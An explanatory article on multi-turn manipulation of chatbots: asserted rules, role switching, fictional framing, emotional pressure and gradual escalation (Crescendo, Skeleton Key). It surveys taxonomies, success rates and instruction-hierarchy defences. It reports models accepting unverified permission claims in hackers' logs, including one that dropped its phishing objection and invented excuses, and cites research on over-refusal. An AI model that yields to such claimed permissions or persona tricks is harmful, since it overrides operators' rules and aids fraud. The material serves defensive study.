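# Multi-stage manipulation of chatbots: new rules, role switches, contradictions, emotional pressure and shifting context

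## How a chatbot reads a conversation, and how a conversation can mislead it

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. Nearly all current chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The companies that build these models train them to decline certain requests, and a business that puts a chatbot on its website can add its own restrictions. A reply that declines a request is called a refusal. People have found many ways around refusals, some of which take only one message. Others take several turns, and by the last one the model does something it would have declined if the user had asked for it at the start. A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply.

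Suppose a museum runs a chatbot for its visitors. The museum, as the operator, writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The prompt lists the opening hours and current exhibitions. It also contains a staff discount code, which the chatbot needs for staff orders in the online shop, and an instruction to keep that code private. A visitor asks for the code. The chatbot declines and offers to help with tickets.

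Another visitor begins by mentioning that she has just started work in the museum shop. She asks about returns and the till, and the chatbot answers her as it would a new colleague. Then she asks for the code in exactly the first visitor's words. The system prompt and the request are unchanged, but the preceding conversation, including the chatbot's own friendly answers, makes the request look like a new employee's routine question. The chatbot may still refuse, but it can't check her story, which is now most of what it has to base its decision on.

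### What the model reads before each reply

The model stores nothing between replies. When the visitor sends her fourth message, the museum's software combines the system prompt, her three earlier messages, the chatbot's three replies and the new message, and sends them to the model as one input, called the context. The software then adds the model's reply to the record, and when she sends her next message, it repeats the process with the longer text.

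Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers who build on its Claude models to send the full conversation history with every request. Anthropic and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also offer to store the conversation on their servers, so the developer's software only has to send new content. The earlier text is still part of the model's input, and OpenAI charges for it as input.

A chatbot processes a conversation as a single string of text. *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide for programmers who work with openly available models, explains that every such model continues a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and that a chat "is still just a sequence of tokens". A chat template is a set of formatting rules that turns the list of messages into that sequence and adds markers to show where each message starts and whether it comes from the system prompt, the user or the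 assistant (the chatbot). With many models, the template also adds a final marker that opens the assistant's next message, and the model continues from there. If a programmer leaves that marker out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

In *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn attacks, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) put the loop into symbols. Simplified to a single conversation, it is:

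r_t ~ V( · | q_t, H_{t−1})

H_t = H_{t−1} ∪ {(q_t, r_t)}

Here q_t is the user's message at turn t, r_t is the reply, V is the model and H_t is the history after that turn. The starting history, H_0, is the system prompt. The sign "~" means that the model draws its reply from a range of possible replies, each with some probability, so the same conversation can end in a refusal on one run and a leak on the next. The lower line adds each reply to the history, where it influences all later replies, and manipulation exploits this. Developers can change what the chatbot appears to have said earlier. Anthropic, for example, lets them insert assistant messages that Claude never wrote. A user at an ordinary chat window can't do this, but can steer what the chatbot says early on, and those words then stay in the context.

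A model can process only a limited amount of text, so earlier messages do not always remain available to it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, says that ChatGPT shortens very long conversations, giving priority to the newest and most relevant material. The user may not know which parts the model still receives.

### How the model tells who is speaking

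The museum wrote one part of this text and a stranger wrote another, so the model needs a way to rank them. OpenAI's Model Spec puts the company's own rules first, then the developer's instructions (here, the museum's), then the user's. The assistant's earlier messages carry no authority and should not influence how it interprets the rules ranked above them. This makes the second visitor's case easy, because the museum said to keep the code private, a visitor cannot overrule the museum, and three friendly replies about the till are not permission.

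The ranking only helps if the model keeps track of who wrote what. It could do this reliably by looking back to the last genuine marker between messages, because these markers are special tokens that only the software can insert. If a user types the same characters, the model receives them as ordinary text. But *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) shows that models also use a message's style and meaning, and formatting that resembles a marker. In ordinary training data, the markers and these other cues agree, so training does little to make a model favor the markers, which an attacker can't fake.

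An experiment in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) shows how weak the official speaker labels can be. The researchers wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from a model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could only pick up the effect of the label. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening in which the model, a small open one from OpenAI, had written out some private reasoning before answering. With the labels in place, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning. The average was 83% when the researchers removed every label, and 85% when they wrapped the whole conversation in the label for user text.

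Ye and colleagues conclude that a model cannot distinguish text that sounds like a given speaker from text by that speaker. That is probably slightly overstated. Edelman and colleagues gave several models conversations with misleading wording or misleading formatting and asked who had sent each message. Both kinds of cue often fooled all the models, but some relied more on wording and others more on formatting. Either way, the museum should not assume that its instruction outweighs a visitor's message merely because the software labelled both correctly.

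### Refusal as a learned tendency

A language model's own refusals come from training. Developers train a network to predict text, then to follow instructions, then to avoid harmful output, and all three stages adjust the same network. The resulting model tends to decline in situations that resemble the ones where it was trained to decline. Some products also have separate filters, which work roughly like a rule that declines any request on a list.

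For years, safety training usually taught a model either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on how harmful the user's prompt seemed, as OpenAI describes in *From hard refusals to safe-completions*. Anything that changes how a request looks can therefore change such a model's answer. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI moved the emphasis to the reply. Training now penalises replies that break the safety policy, more heavily for worse breaches, and rewards safe replies for being helpful. In principle this makes a misleading conversation less effective, because dangerous instructions are dangerous whoever asks for them. It helps much less with the discount code, because those sixteen characters are harmless in themselves and whether the chatbot should hand them over depends entirely on who is asking.

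Developers do not claim that training makes a model follow their written rules exactly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists reasons why the company's models still depart from the Model Spec. One is that training cannot cover every situation. Another is that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

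The most influential account of why refusals give way is *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two causes. One is competing objectives. A model has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a request can set the first two against the third. In one test on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, the user told the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. Training rewards following harmless instructions about wording, and a refusal almost never follows such an opening in ordinary text, so the model went on to answer. When the researchers replaced the cheerful opening with a plain "Hello!", the effect vanished. Staying in character works in a similar way. If a user has given the model detailed instructions for playing someone who never declines, a refusal breaks both the instructions and the pattern of the text.

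The other proposed cause is mismatched generalization. A model learns language from text that covers far more than its safety training does, so it can do things in settings where it never learned to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes this explanation as the starting hypothesis for new experiments.

Both causes carry over to conversations. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024), an early study of multi-turn dialogue, argued that following the user from one turn to the next is a form of helpfulness that competes with safety, and that safety training had included few multi-turn conversations. *MT-JailBench* (2026) adds another cause, the model's tendency to stay consistent with earlier turns. By the time the user states the real request, the model may already have accepted part of the framing or written text that makes a refusal less likely. This weakness is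 hard to train away because a chatbot has to build on earlier messages to be useful over more than one. A museum, for example, would want its chatbot to remember earlier questions.

Models' internal representations also provide some evidence. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined Crescendo, an attack that moves from harmless requests towards a prohibited one in small steps. A classifier used in the experiments separated single-turn harmful and benign examples with 99.7% accuracy. At the end of a full Crescendo conversation, however, the model's representation of its prohibited reply was closer to the benign examples than to the harmful ones. When the researchers gave the model only the last turn, the representations formed a distinct cluster. They offer this as a possible explanation of the attack, and that level of confidence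 seems right.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and success rates

In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse, through a single input or a whole conversation. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes, such as a web page or an email, and the user may be innocent. For example, if the museum's chatbot summarised online reviews, somebody could post a review containing an order to print the discount code. Edelman and colleagues planted fake user messages in the results that current models received from software tools. In their simplest test, the planted task succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, against which it succeeded 72.5% of the time.

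People use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" inconsistently, which causes some confusion. Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, treats them as different things. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) counts jailbreaking as a subset of injection and uses "direct" injection for attacks that arrive in the user's own messages. The narrower meaning of injection, instructions hidden in material the chatbot processes, is more useful for thinking about conversations because it keeps clear whom the defender has to watch.

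The museum's code is a borderline case under any of these definitions, because nobody is asking for harmful content. If the code leaks, the model's training to put the operator's instruction above the user's request has failed. Serpa and colleagues ran almost the same test on 363 models. They gave each model a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it, then had an AI agent, steered by a human researcher, try to talk the model into revealing the code. The agent got the code from 296 of them. They note that such a leak does not show that a model would also produce dangerous material. They advise operators to keep secrets out of the system prompt altogether, and a real museum should follow that advice.

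Studies in this field usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts or conversations in which the model produced the prohibited output. The figure of 296 out of 363 is instead the share of models that leaked at least once, however many tries that took, so it does not show how often any one model leaks. Such measures can differ widely. *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) reports an average success rate of 56.2% against GPT-4, although the attack eventually worked on 98% of tasks.

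A person or model, called the judge, also has to decide what counts as a failure. This is easy for a secret code, because the judge only has to check whether the exact characters appear in the reply. Harmful advice is harder to judge. Wei and colleagues sorted replies into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases but did not score the answers' accuracy, so a confident but useless answer counted as a successful attack. In Li and colleagues' scheme, the judge scores each output, and the attack succeeds if any score reaches a set threshold before the turns run out. A success rate of this kind depends on the threshold and on how many turns the attacker had.

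### From persona prompts to whole conversations

Jailbreaking became a popular pastime soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Users traded prompts on social media, the best known of which told the model to play DAN, a character without the usual restrictions. Companies trained their models against the prompts in circulation, and users wrote new ones. By mid-2023 Wei and colleagues could use their two principles to build attacks that worked on more than 96% of the harmful requests they tried with GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, including every request drawn from the companies' own red teaming (attacks authorised to find weaknesses). Both models have long been retired. Most of the attacks used a single message, as did most of the tests that followed.

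In a method called PAIR, one model attacks another and revises its prompt after each failure. According to *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), it succeeds in about twenty queries. The process resembles a conversation, but it produces a single refined prompt. In 2024, researchers began studying attacks spread over a conversation, first with *Speak Out of Turn* and Crescendo and then with a collection of 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people. These jailbreaks exploited the flow of a dialogue in ways that automated single-turn attacks did not reproduce. Other studies looked at long exchanges more generally. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) cites some in which models performed much worse over many turns than over one, and others in which persuasion over several turns changed the models' positions.

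Researchers then developed new attacks faster than anyone could compare them. Most attacks came with their own judge, limit on attempts and rule for retrying, so a higher success rate might reflect a better idea or just more attempts. *MT-JailBench* was designed to hold those conditions fixed. Li and colleagues also ran controlled comparisons and found evidence that success depends more on how deliberately the attacker spreads the request across turns than on the length of the conversation or the number of messages.

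## The kinds of manipulative move and how researchers sort them

Researchers have no common vocabulary for the ways people manipulate a chatbot over a conversation. In one study, "role play" means a character that the model plays, while in another it can mean a false identity that the user claims. A success rate for "role play" therefore means little without the study's definition. Most of these manipulative moves fit into six categories.

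An asserted rule is a user's claim that the model's rules have changed or that the user has special permission. For example, a visitor might tell the museum's chatbot that management lifted the restriction on the discount code that morning. The context then contains a sentence that resembles an instruction from the museum.

Role switching means asking the model to speak as a different character, or changing who the user claims to be. The visitor could ask the chatbot to answer as a retired cashier. She could also say she is a tourist and later claim to be the shop manager.

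Hypothetical framing places the request inside a story, game, thought experiment or imagined world. The visitor asks for a story about a museum shop in which somebody reads the code off a card. If the chatbot put the real code in the story, the visitor could use it.

In a contradiction, the user claims that the model's instructions or earlier replies conflict and that complying is the only way to resolve the conflict. For example, the visitor argues that the chatbot offered to help with staff orders and a staff order needs the code, so refusing would contradict its offer.

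Emotional pressure covers pleading, flattery, guilt, threats and urgency. For example, a visitor might write that she will lose her job if the order doesn't go through by noon.

A context shift changes what the conversation appears to be about, so that a later request looks routine. Attackers often combine it with gradual escalation, the small steps used in the Crescendo attack. The visitor who asked about returns and the till before asking for the code used both.

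### Four published schemes

The best-known schemes come from different kinds of work. For *SafeDialBench*, a test set of multi-turn dialogues by Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025), annotators started from one of seven strategies and steered a conversation with a live model to carry it out. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) sorts automated attacks by Cisco, the network equipment company, into five families. Cisco's follow-up on closed models, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), also reports on five and omits a sixth, "artifact", because it had too few tests per model. Conley and Chang describe their labels as "analytic coordinates rather than as claims of ground truth intent", which is a sensible caution for any of these schemes.

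The 537 human-written conversations in the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset are classified under seven tactics. Li, Han and colleagues say in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that these tactics grew out of dozens of commercial red-teaming projects. Red teamers labeled each jailbreak with its dominant tactic, even if the conversation combined several.

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, merged older schemes into seven families, each with subcategories. They refined the result by watching 48 master's students in Rome attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, in two-hour sessions. They then labelled the 1,364 conversations by hand, with as many labels as each needed.

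The table matches these labels to the six categories. The matches follow the published definitions, and a few of them are close calls.

| Category | Cao and colleagues (SafeDialBench) | Chang and colleagues (Cisco) | Li, Han and colleagues (Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks) | Giarrusso and colleagues (Italian taxonomy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted rules | None | None | None | Privilege escalation |
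| Role switching | Role play | Role-play / persona adoption | Request framing | Impersonation and fictional scenarios |
| Hypothetical framing | Scene construct | None | Request framing | Impersonation and fictional scenarios |
| Contradiction | Fallacy attack | None | None | Goal-conflicting attacks; persuasion (by logic) |
| Emotional pressure | None | None | Request framing | Persuasion |
| Context shift and gradual escalation | Topic change; probing question; reference attack | Crescendo / incremental escalation; contextual ambiguity / misdirection; information decomposition and reassembly | Hidden intention streamline | Data poisoning |
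| No close match | Purpose reverse | Refusal reframe / redirection | Direct request; echoing; injection; obfuscation; output format | Encoding and obfuscation; cognitive overload and attention misalignment |

All four schemes have a label for approaching the goal gradually, and three have one for role-play, but they agree on little else. Only the Italian taxonomy has a family for asserted rules, which includes claims that the model is in administrator mode or that somebody has already jailbroken it. Only the Italian taxonomy and the human dataset mention emotion, and the human dataset lists it as one example of request framing, alongside fiction and urgency. A museum worried about visitors who claim permission would therefore learn little from SafeDialBench's or Cisco's per-strategy results.

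Several labels in the bottom row concern the form of the text. Obfuscation hides a request behind odd symbols, synonyms or harmless data, which a user can do in a single message. A direct request involves no manipulation. Cisco's "refusal reframe" is harder to place because it describes any message sent after the model has declined, and that message could contain a claimed job, a story or a plea.

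### One label, different moves

Role-play is the label most likely to mislead, because the role can belong to the model or to the user. Cao and colleagues define it as exploiting the model's consistency within a role it has taken on. Conley and Chang write that real attackers "adopt personas", which means the user plays the role. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) separate the two in *PIAtlas*, a taxonomy of prompt injections: a persona given to the model changes the situation in which it acts, whereas a person who claims a role gives it a reason to comply. (They count a user's own messages as injection when these override an operator's instructions, so the museum's code falls within their scope.) The two call for different countermeasures. The museum can check a claimed job outside the chat, for example with a staff login, but a login doesn't help when the chatbot itself is playing a retired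 cashier.

They also distinguish real purposes from invented worlds. A user who says she needs something for research is making a claim about the real world, which may be true, while a user who asks for a story is not. Giarrusso and colleagues put both in the same family, which makes counting easier but groups checkable claims that could be false with fiction that nobody needs to believe.

Some terms are also used in unusual ways. "Data poisoning" normally means tampering with a model's training data, but in the Italian taxonomy it means filling the conversation with false premises, bad examples or gradually worsening requests. In the human dataset, "injection" means supplying a specific input to get a particular outcome, which describes much ordinary prompting and need not involve instructions hidden in a web page.

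Conversely, researchers can give one attack many names, as these three reasonable descriptions of Crescendo show. Cisco has a family of attacks named after it. Li, Han and colleagues call it the closest relative of their "hidden intention streamline", a series of turns that seem harmless in isolation. Damianakis and Psounis classify it as commitment, a social engineering technique, spread over several turns.

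### What a message says and how the messages are arranged

Much of this confusion comes from sorting messages and attacks at the same time. A visitor's message that she has just started working in the shop is role switching wherever it appears, but it can be part of different attacks. She might use it to open a long, patient conversation, as a second attempt after a plea failed, or in one of five chats she has open side by side.

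*CivicShield* (2026), a proposed defence for government chatbots, mixes these questions in its list of eight families of multi-turn attack. One family, puzzle decomposition, spreads the pieces of a request across turns. Another, reinforcement-learning dialogue, describes how somebody built the attacker, a model that learns by trial and error which sequence of turns works. Such a model could well discover puzzle decomposition, and its conversations would then belong to both families.

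Two systematizations from 2026 each address a single question. Damianakis and Psounis classify only how the text is built, and they label multi-turn attacks one turn at a time. Their six classes are based on what the attacker changes while keeping the request the same: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how legible it is, the reason to comply, the situation, or the form of the reply. They compared these classes with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that required a seventh, though they consider the number provisional.

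The other, from August, is the survey by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues that supplied the formula for a chatbot's reply. They ignore the wording and ask how the attacker organizes a harmful intent across messages. Their search turned up 45 methods that use at least two turns or coordinate several conversations. They left out single prompts that merely contain a fake dialogue. Two more lines describe the attacker, again simplified to one conversation:

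σ_t ~ μ( · | σ_{t−1}, H_{t−1})

q_t ~ π( · | T, H_{t−1}, σ_t)

T is the attacker's goal, and σ_t is the strategy at turn t. The rule μ produces that strategy from the previous one and the history so far, H_{t−1}. The rule π then generates the next message, q_t, from the goal, the history and the strategy. The survey's four dimensions correspond to the four places in this loop where the attacker can organize the attack.

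In dialogue escalation, the manipulator uses earlier messages to prepare for later ones, as when the visitor asks about the till before asking about the code. This dimension includes building up agreement, shifting the model's attention, and splitting a request into harmless-looking parts within one conversation.

In strategy refinement, the attacker works on σ. The visitor wants the same code throughout, but she plans how to get it and typically changes the plan when the chatbot resists. An automated attacker can do this by using a score to identify which attempts came closest, or by having a language model read each refusal and suggest another approach. The dimension also includes plans that someone wrote in advance and never revised, so "strategy planning" would have been a better name.

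With trajectory branching, the attacker explores several versions of the conversation and uses what happens in one to decide what to try in another. Five unrelated attempts wouldn't count, but the visitor would be branching if, for example, she noticed that the chatbot talks more freely about online orders than about the till and then asked about online orders in her other chats.

Session splitting divides T itself across several separate conversations. The visitor asks for a different fragment of information in each one and puts the answers together on paper, so no single conversation contains the whole request. Only three of the methods in the survey's main table do this, while eight branch.

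Li and colleagues chose these dimensions partly because they determine how much a defender has to see to detect manipulation. Someone who reads one whole chat can in principle recognise an escalating dialogue, but branching and splitting may become visible only when the museum connects chats that look unrelated.

A method can belong to several dimensions. The researchers file Crescendo under both dialogue escalation and strategy refinement, since it builds on the model's replies and adjusts when the model refuses. The human jailbreaks fall under escalation, refinement and branching, unsurprisingly, since a person can do all three in half an hour.

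### Why real conversations combine categories

The moves support one another. A visitor who claims to work in the shop has a reason to ask for the code. Her small questions about the till make the claim more believable, and a queue of waiting customers explains why she can't ask a colleague. If she is refused, she also has a reason to add something new.

Even a single text often combines several kinds of move. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from existing benchmarks, and only 38.3% belonged to a single class. In the Italian data, the counts for the seven families add up to 2,296 across 1,364 conversations, although 110 conversations used no technique. Benign context framing, the claim of a respectable purpose such as research, appeared alone in 51 conversations and alongside other techniques in 240.

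When conversations combine several techniques, the success rate for one category doesn't isolate that technique's effect. Giarrusso and colleagues count 105 successes among the 696 conversations that involved impersonation or fiction (15.1%), but many of those conversations also used other techniques. The human dataset avoids double counting by allowing one tactic per jailbreak, but its totals then depend on which tactic each red teamer thought mattered most. To measure the effect of one technique, researchers have to add or remove it while keeping the rest of the conversation fixed.

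### How firm the categories are

The best evidence on the four dimensions of intent is a check by a second reviewer. The two reviewers independently agreed on 40 of the 45 methods (89%) and settled the other five by discussion. That is good agreement for a scheme that allows several labels per method, but the sample is small and the reviewers were applying definitions from the same project.

Some of the disagreements were about whether an attacker revised its strategy during the conversation or had prepared the changes beforehand. Others were about whether several branches were coordinated exploration or separate attempts. The reviewers resolved both kinds by going back to the papers, which describe how each attack works behind the scenes. A museum employee who has only a chat log can see that the visitor changed her story after a refusal, but not whether she had planned the change. The agreement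 on 40 out of 45 therefore supports using the dimensions to sort published methods, but it is much weaker evidence for using them to label real conversations.

Labelling conversations by technique can be unreliable. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the successful dialogues from their challenge, except those about hidden words and system prompts, and asked it which techniques they used. On average, it recovered 22% of the human labels at the level of the seven families, and 26% when its instructions included the taxonomy. A current model might well do better than GPT-5, which dates from 2025. The low score may also reflect the labels, since families such as persuasion and goal conflict leave plenty of room for judgment.

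Damianakis and Psounis got far closer agreement by writing a test for each class that a reader can apply to the words alone, with rules for borderline cases. On 300 texts, a language model's class labels matched the first author's with a score of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The first author helped design the scheme, so an outsider would probably agree less often. Still, the closer agreement suggests that categories for what a message says can be quite reliable if their definitions are precise enough.

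## Asserted new rules and claimed permission

The visitor who says that management lifted the restriction on the discount code this morning is claiming that the museum's instruction no longer applies, not asking the chatbot to disobey it. If she is right, the chatbot should give her the code; otherwise, the instruction stands. The chatbot can't check with the manager, and it receives her claim in the same string of text as the museum's instruction.

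However authoritative her message sounds, the museum's instruction outranks it, as Damianakis and Psounis note. But a model that judges speakers partly by style may give her message some of the weight of a real policy notice if it reads like one. A model can also correctly identify her as a visitor but mistake her request for information about what the museum wants.

Such claims take three forms. One is that the policy has changed for everybody. This should be the easiest to resist, because a museum that really changed its policy would normally edit the system prompt.

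A user who claims an exemption accepts the rule but says it doesn't cover her, because she is the shop manager or is testing the system. This is more plausible than an asserted new rule, since the museum's rule does have exceptions (the code is there for staff orders). Whether she qualifies depends on who she is, which the chatbot can't establish from the conversation.

The user can also redefine what counts as a safe answer. For example, the visitor might propose that the chatbot print the code with a note that only staff may use it. This would let the chatbot break the rule while appearing to respect its purpose, and the proposal contains no factual claim to check.

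### Skeleton Key

Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* describes the best-known attack of this last kind, which dates from 2024. The model first refuses a dangerous request. The user then says that the setting is safe and the people involved are trained researchers, and asks the model to add a rule to its guidelines that it should answer with a warning instead of refusing. A model that accepted would confirm the update and then answer direct requests on any subject.

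The move combines an exemption with a redefinition. The user also asks the model to add a rule rather than drop one, and the request to attach a warning resembles the harmless formatting instructions that models learn to follow.

In April and May 2024, Microsoft found that the attack worked on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B. The testers tried subjects from explosives to self-harm, and the affected models complied fully, with the warning on top. Microsoft did not report how often the attack succeeded. GPT-4 resisted when the request came in a user message, but not when it came in the system message, which most products don't let users write. Microsoft took this as a sign that separating system messages from user messages was already helping.

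Microsoft told the other developers about the attack before publishing. It updated the software behind its own Copilot assistants and used Prompt Shields, a filter in its Azure cloud service, to detect and block the attack. It advised customers to filter the model's outputs as well as its inputs, and to monitor for abuse with a separate AI system. An output filter suits this attack particularly well, because dangerous instructions are just as dangerous with a warning above them. All seven models are now long out of date.

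### Permission claims in attackers' own logs

Simpler claims still worked two years later. *Keep going bro you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, analyzes prompt logs from people who used AI for hacking, fraud and security research. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had exposed the files by accident. The logs came from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, tools in which a model can write software and often run commands.

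Talos found no sophisticated tricks. Most of the time the user wrote something like "I'm allowed to do this" and the model went ahead. Users often said that they owned the equipment they were targeting. Others called the work a capture-the-flag contest, which is a hacking competition with practice targets, or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. (Some also split the work across sessions.)

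In one case, an operator planned to email a huge list of old addresses under the pretext of an account update. The model objected that some of these people had never signed up and called the plan close to phishing. The operator replied that the addresses belonged to former users of his own site. The model reversed its assessment based on this one unverified sentence and invented an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies.

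Another operator, who was building a chatbot for scams, wrote in the model's saved memory that all targets had prior approval. The context of every later session then included this claim, so the operator never had to argue for it again. Such a note deserves at most the authority of a user's message, but a model may treat it as part of its setup when it appears at the start of a session.

Some models asked for a link to the bug bounty programme or a written statement of what the user could test. In one operator's 64 sessions, the model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, but elsewhere it accepted a short claim of ownership and attacked passwords. Asking for a document is better than accepting a claim alone, but a user who lies about permission may also forge the document.

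Cisco Talos calls the sample a "significant corpus" and presents it through case studies, but doesn't give the number of logs, users or requests, so "most of the time" can't be converted into a success rate. The sample also leaves out anyone careful enough to hide their files. The analysts often couldn't tell whether a user was a criminal or a genuine tester, so some of the claims that worked may have been true. The logs are good evidence that commercial tools accepted unverified claims of permission in real use, but they don't reliably show how often.

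A controlled comparison using older models had similar results. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) put AI agents under several kinds of pressure to break workplace rules, such as keeping audit logs and encrypting sensitive data. Claimed permission from an executive was the most effective, reducing compliance by nearly 49% on average. With such permission, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 70B followed the rules in at most 36% of cases.

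### When the chatbot writes its own identity test

A model that rejects an unsupported claim can still be led to accept it over the next few turns through its own responses. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, told five chatbots that the user had helped to develop them, and all five rejected the claim. The researchers then asked each chatbot to write questions that only a real developer could answer, and supplied detailed answers that they had prepared using public information.

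Claude refused to set the test because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT set one but said the test could show only knowledge, not identity. Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 set the test, graded it and declared the user verified, and Llama 3.2 also accepted the claim. All three had only more text to go on than when the user first made the claim. The museum's visitor could do the same by inviting the chatbot to quiz her about the shop, although it has no staff records to check her answers against.

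Despite the mistaken verdicts, Qwen and Mistral said that the verified status brought no new privileges, and Llama kept refusing requests for passwords and server details. The answers from Qwen and Mistral are limited evidence, because the researchers asked the models whether their behaviour would change, and a model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong. The experiment was also small, but it separates being wrong about who the user is from giving that user something forbidden, two failures that a single jailbreak score would combine.

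### The instruction hierarchy

Developers' main response is to train models to rank instructions by source. Wallace and colleagues proposed this "instruction hierarchy" in 2024, with the system message first, then the user, then material from tools such as web searches. OpenAI later added a level for developers, between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule exactly. Let B_0 be the set of all possible replies, and let C_i be the replies that satisfy the instructions of the i-th source, counting from the top. Then:

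B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i, if at least one reply is in both sets

B_i = B_{i−1}, otherwise

The model obeys each source unless that would mean disobeying a higher one. The museum's instruction rules out every reply that contains the code. The chatbot should answer in French if the visitor asks it to, because it can do so without including the code, but it should ignore a request for the code itself.

The rule depends on the model correctly identifying what each source has said. A visitor who announces a new policy is trying to change what the model includes in the museum's set, C_i, before it does any ranking. The model therefore also has to learn to take the museum's wishes only from the museum's messages, not from other people's reports of them.

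Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks with a clear right answer. Each task had a high-priority instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program to check the reply. A second model wrote lower-priority messages to make GPT-5-Mini fail, tried them out and revised them. GPT-5-Mini earned a reward whenever its reply passed the check. Its average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks, and its robustness against human red teamers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The trained model also did better on attacks that inserted a fake system message giving the user authority, which its training had not included.

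A model can do well on such tasks by refusing whenever a password comes up. To discourage this, the researchers included cases in which the high-priority message says that the password isn't confidential and a refusal counts as a failure. GPT-5-Mini passed 79% of a test of this kind before training and all of it afterwards, so it had learned to accept permission given in a high-priority message. Two other scores dropped a little. Its score on a similar test from another source fell from 91% to 90%, and a measure of how much users like its replies fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

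Other models vary widely in how often they follow the system prompt when it conflicts with the user. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on such conflicts, and on average they followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time. GPT 5.4 followed it 98.3% of the time and Qwen 3 235B only 60.4%. For restrictions on disclosing information, such as the museum's, the average was 82.0%.

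When the researchers stated a rule plainly in the system prompt and the user directly asked the model to break it, average compliance with the rule was 78.3%. It rose to 93.2% when they strengthened the rule, partly by telling the model to ignore attempts to override it. An extra sentence or two could therefore help the museum a good deal, at least against a single message, since every task had only one user turn.

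### How well the hierarchy holds over several turns

Much less has been measured over several turns. In *IHDec*, Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on single-turn and multi-turn conflicts over simple rules, such as how a reply should end. In the multi-turn versions, the user contradicted the system prompt either only in an earlier turn or in both the earlier and the current turn. The table gives the share of conflicts in which the model followed the system prompt.

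| Model and method | Single-turn conflict | Multi-turn conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | 15.1% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with ISE | 26.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with IHDec | 52.1% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, no defence | 31.3% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, no defence | 27.7% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3 8B with VerIH | 47.6% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3 8B with IHDec | 43.8% | 41.9% |

ISE trains a model with an extra signal that marks each speaker's text, and VerIH trains it to reason about which instruction should take priority. Liu and colleagues' claim that existing defences "collapse dramatically" over several turns holds for ISE but not for VerIH. VerIH and Llama with no defence both did slightly better over several turns than over one. Nearly all the scores are low, which is more striking than how they change over several turns.

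The researchers also measured how much each speaker influences a reply. For a speaker R, they removed R's text from the context and calculated how far the model's probabilities for the first token moved:

I(R) = JSD( P( · | context) ‖ P( · | context without R) )

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. When the ISE-trained model handled a single turn correctly, the system prompt usually had more influence than the user. Over several turns it no longer did, even when the model still answered correctly. This is probably because the earlier exchange already contains a reply in the user's preferred format, and models tend to continue a pattern. IHDec, the researchers' defence, checks for this reversal and shifts the probabilities back towards the higher-ranking speaker's instructions as the model writes.

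These results can't be applied to the leading commercial models, which are far larger and score far higher on single-turn conflicts. A dispute about how a reply should end also differs from a claim of permission. The commercial models' high single-turn scores don't show how they would respond to a visitor who spends ten turns trying to establish that she is the manager.

### When the permission is real

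Some users who say they have permission do have it. A company may hire a security tester to attack its systems, and the tester's questions will resemble a criminal's. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 legitimate single-turn requests from a contest in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The three models they tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests.

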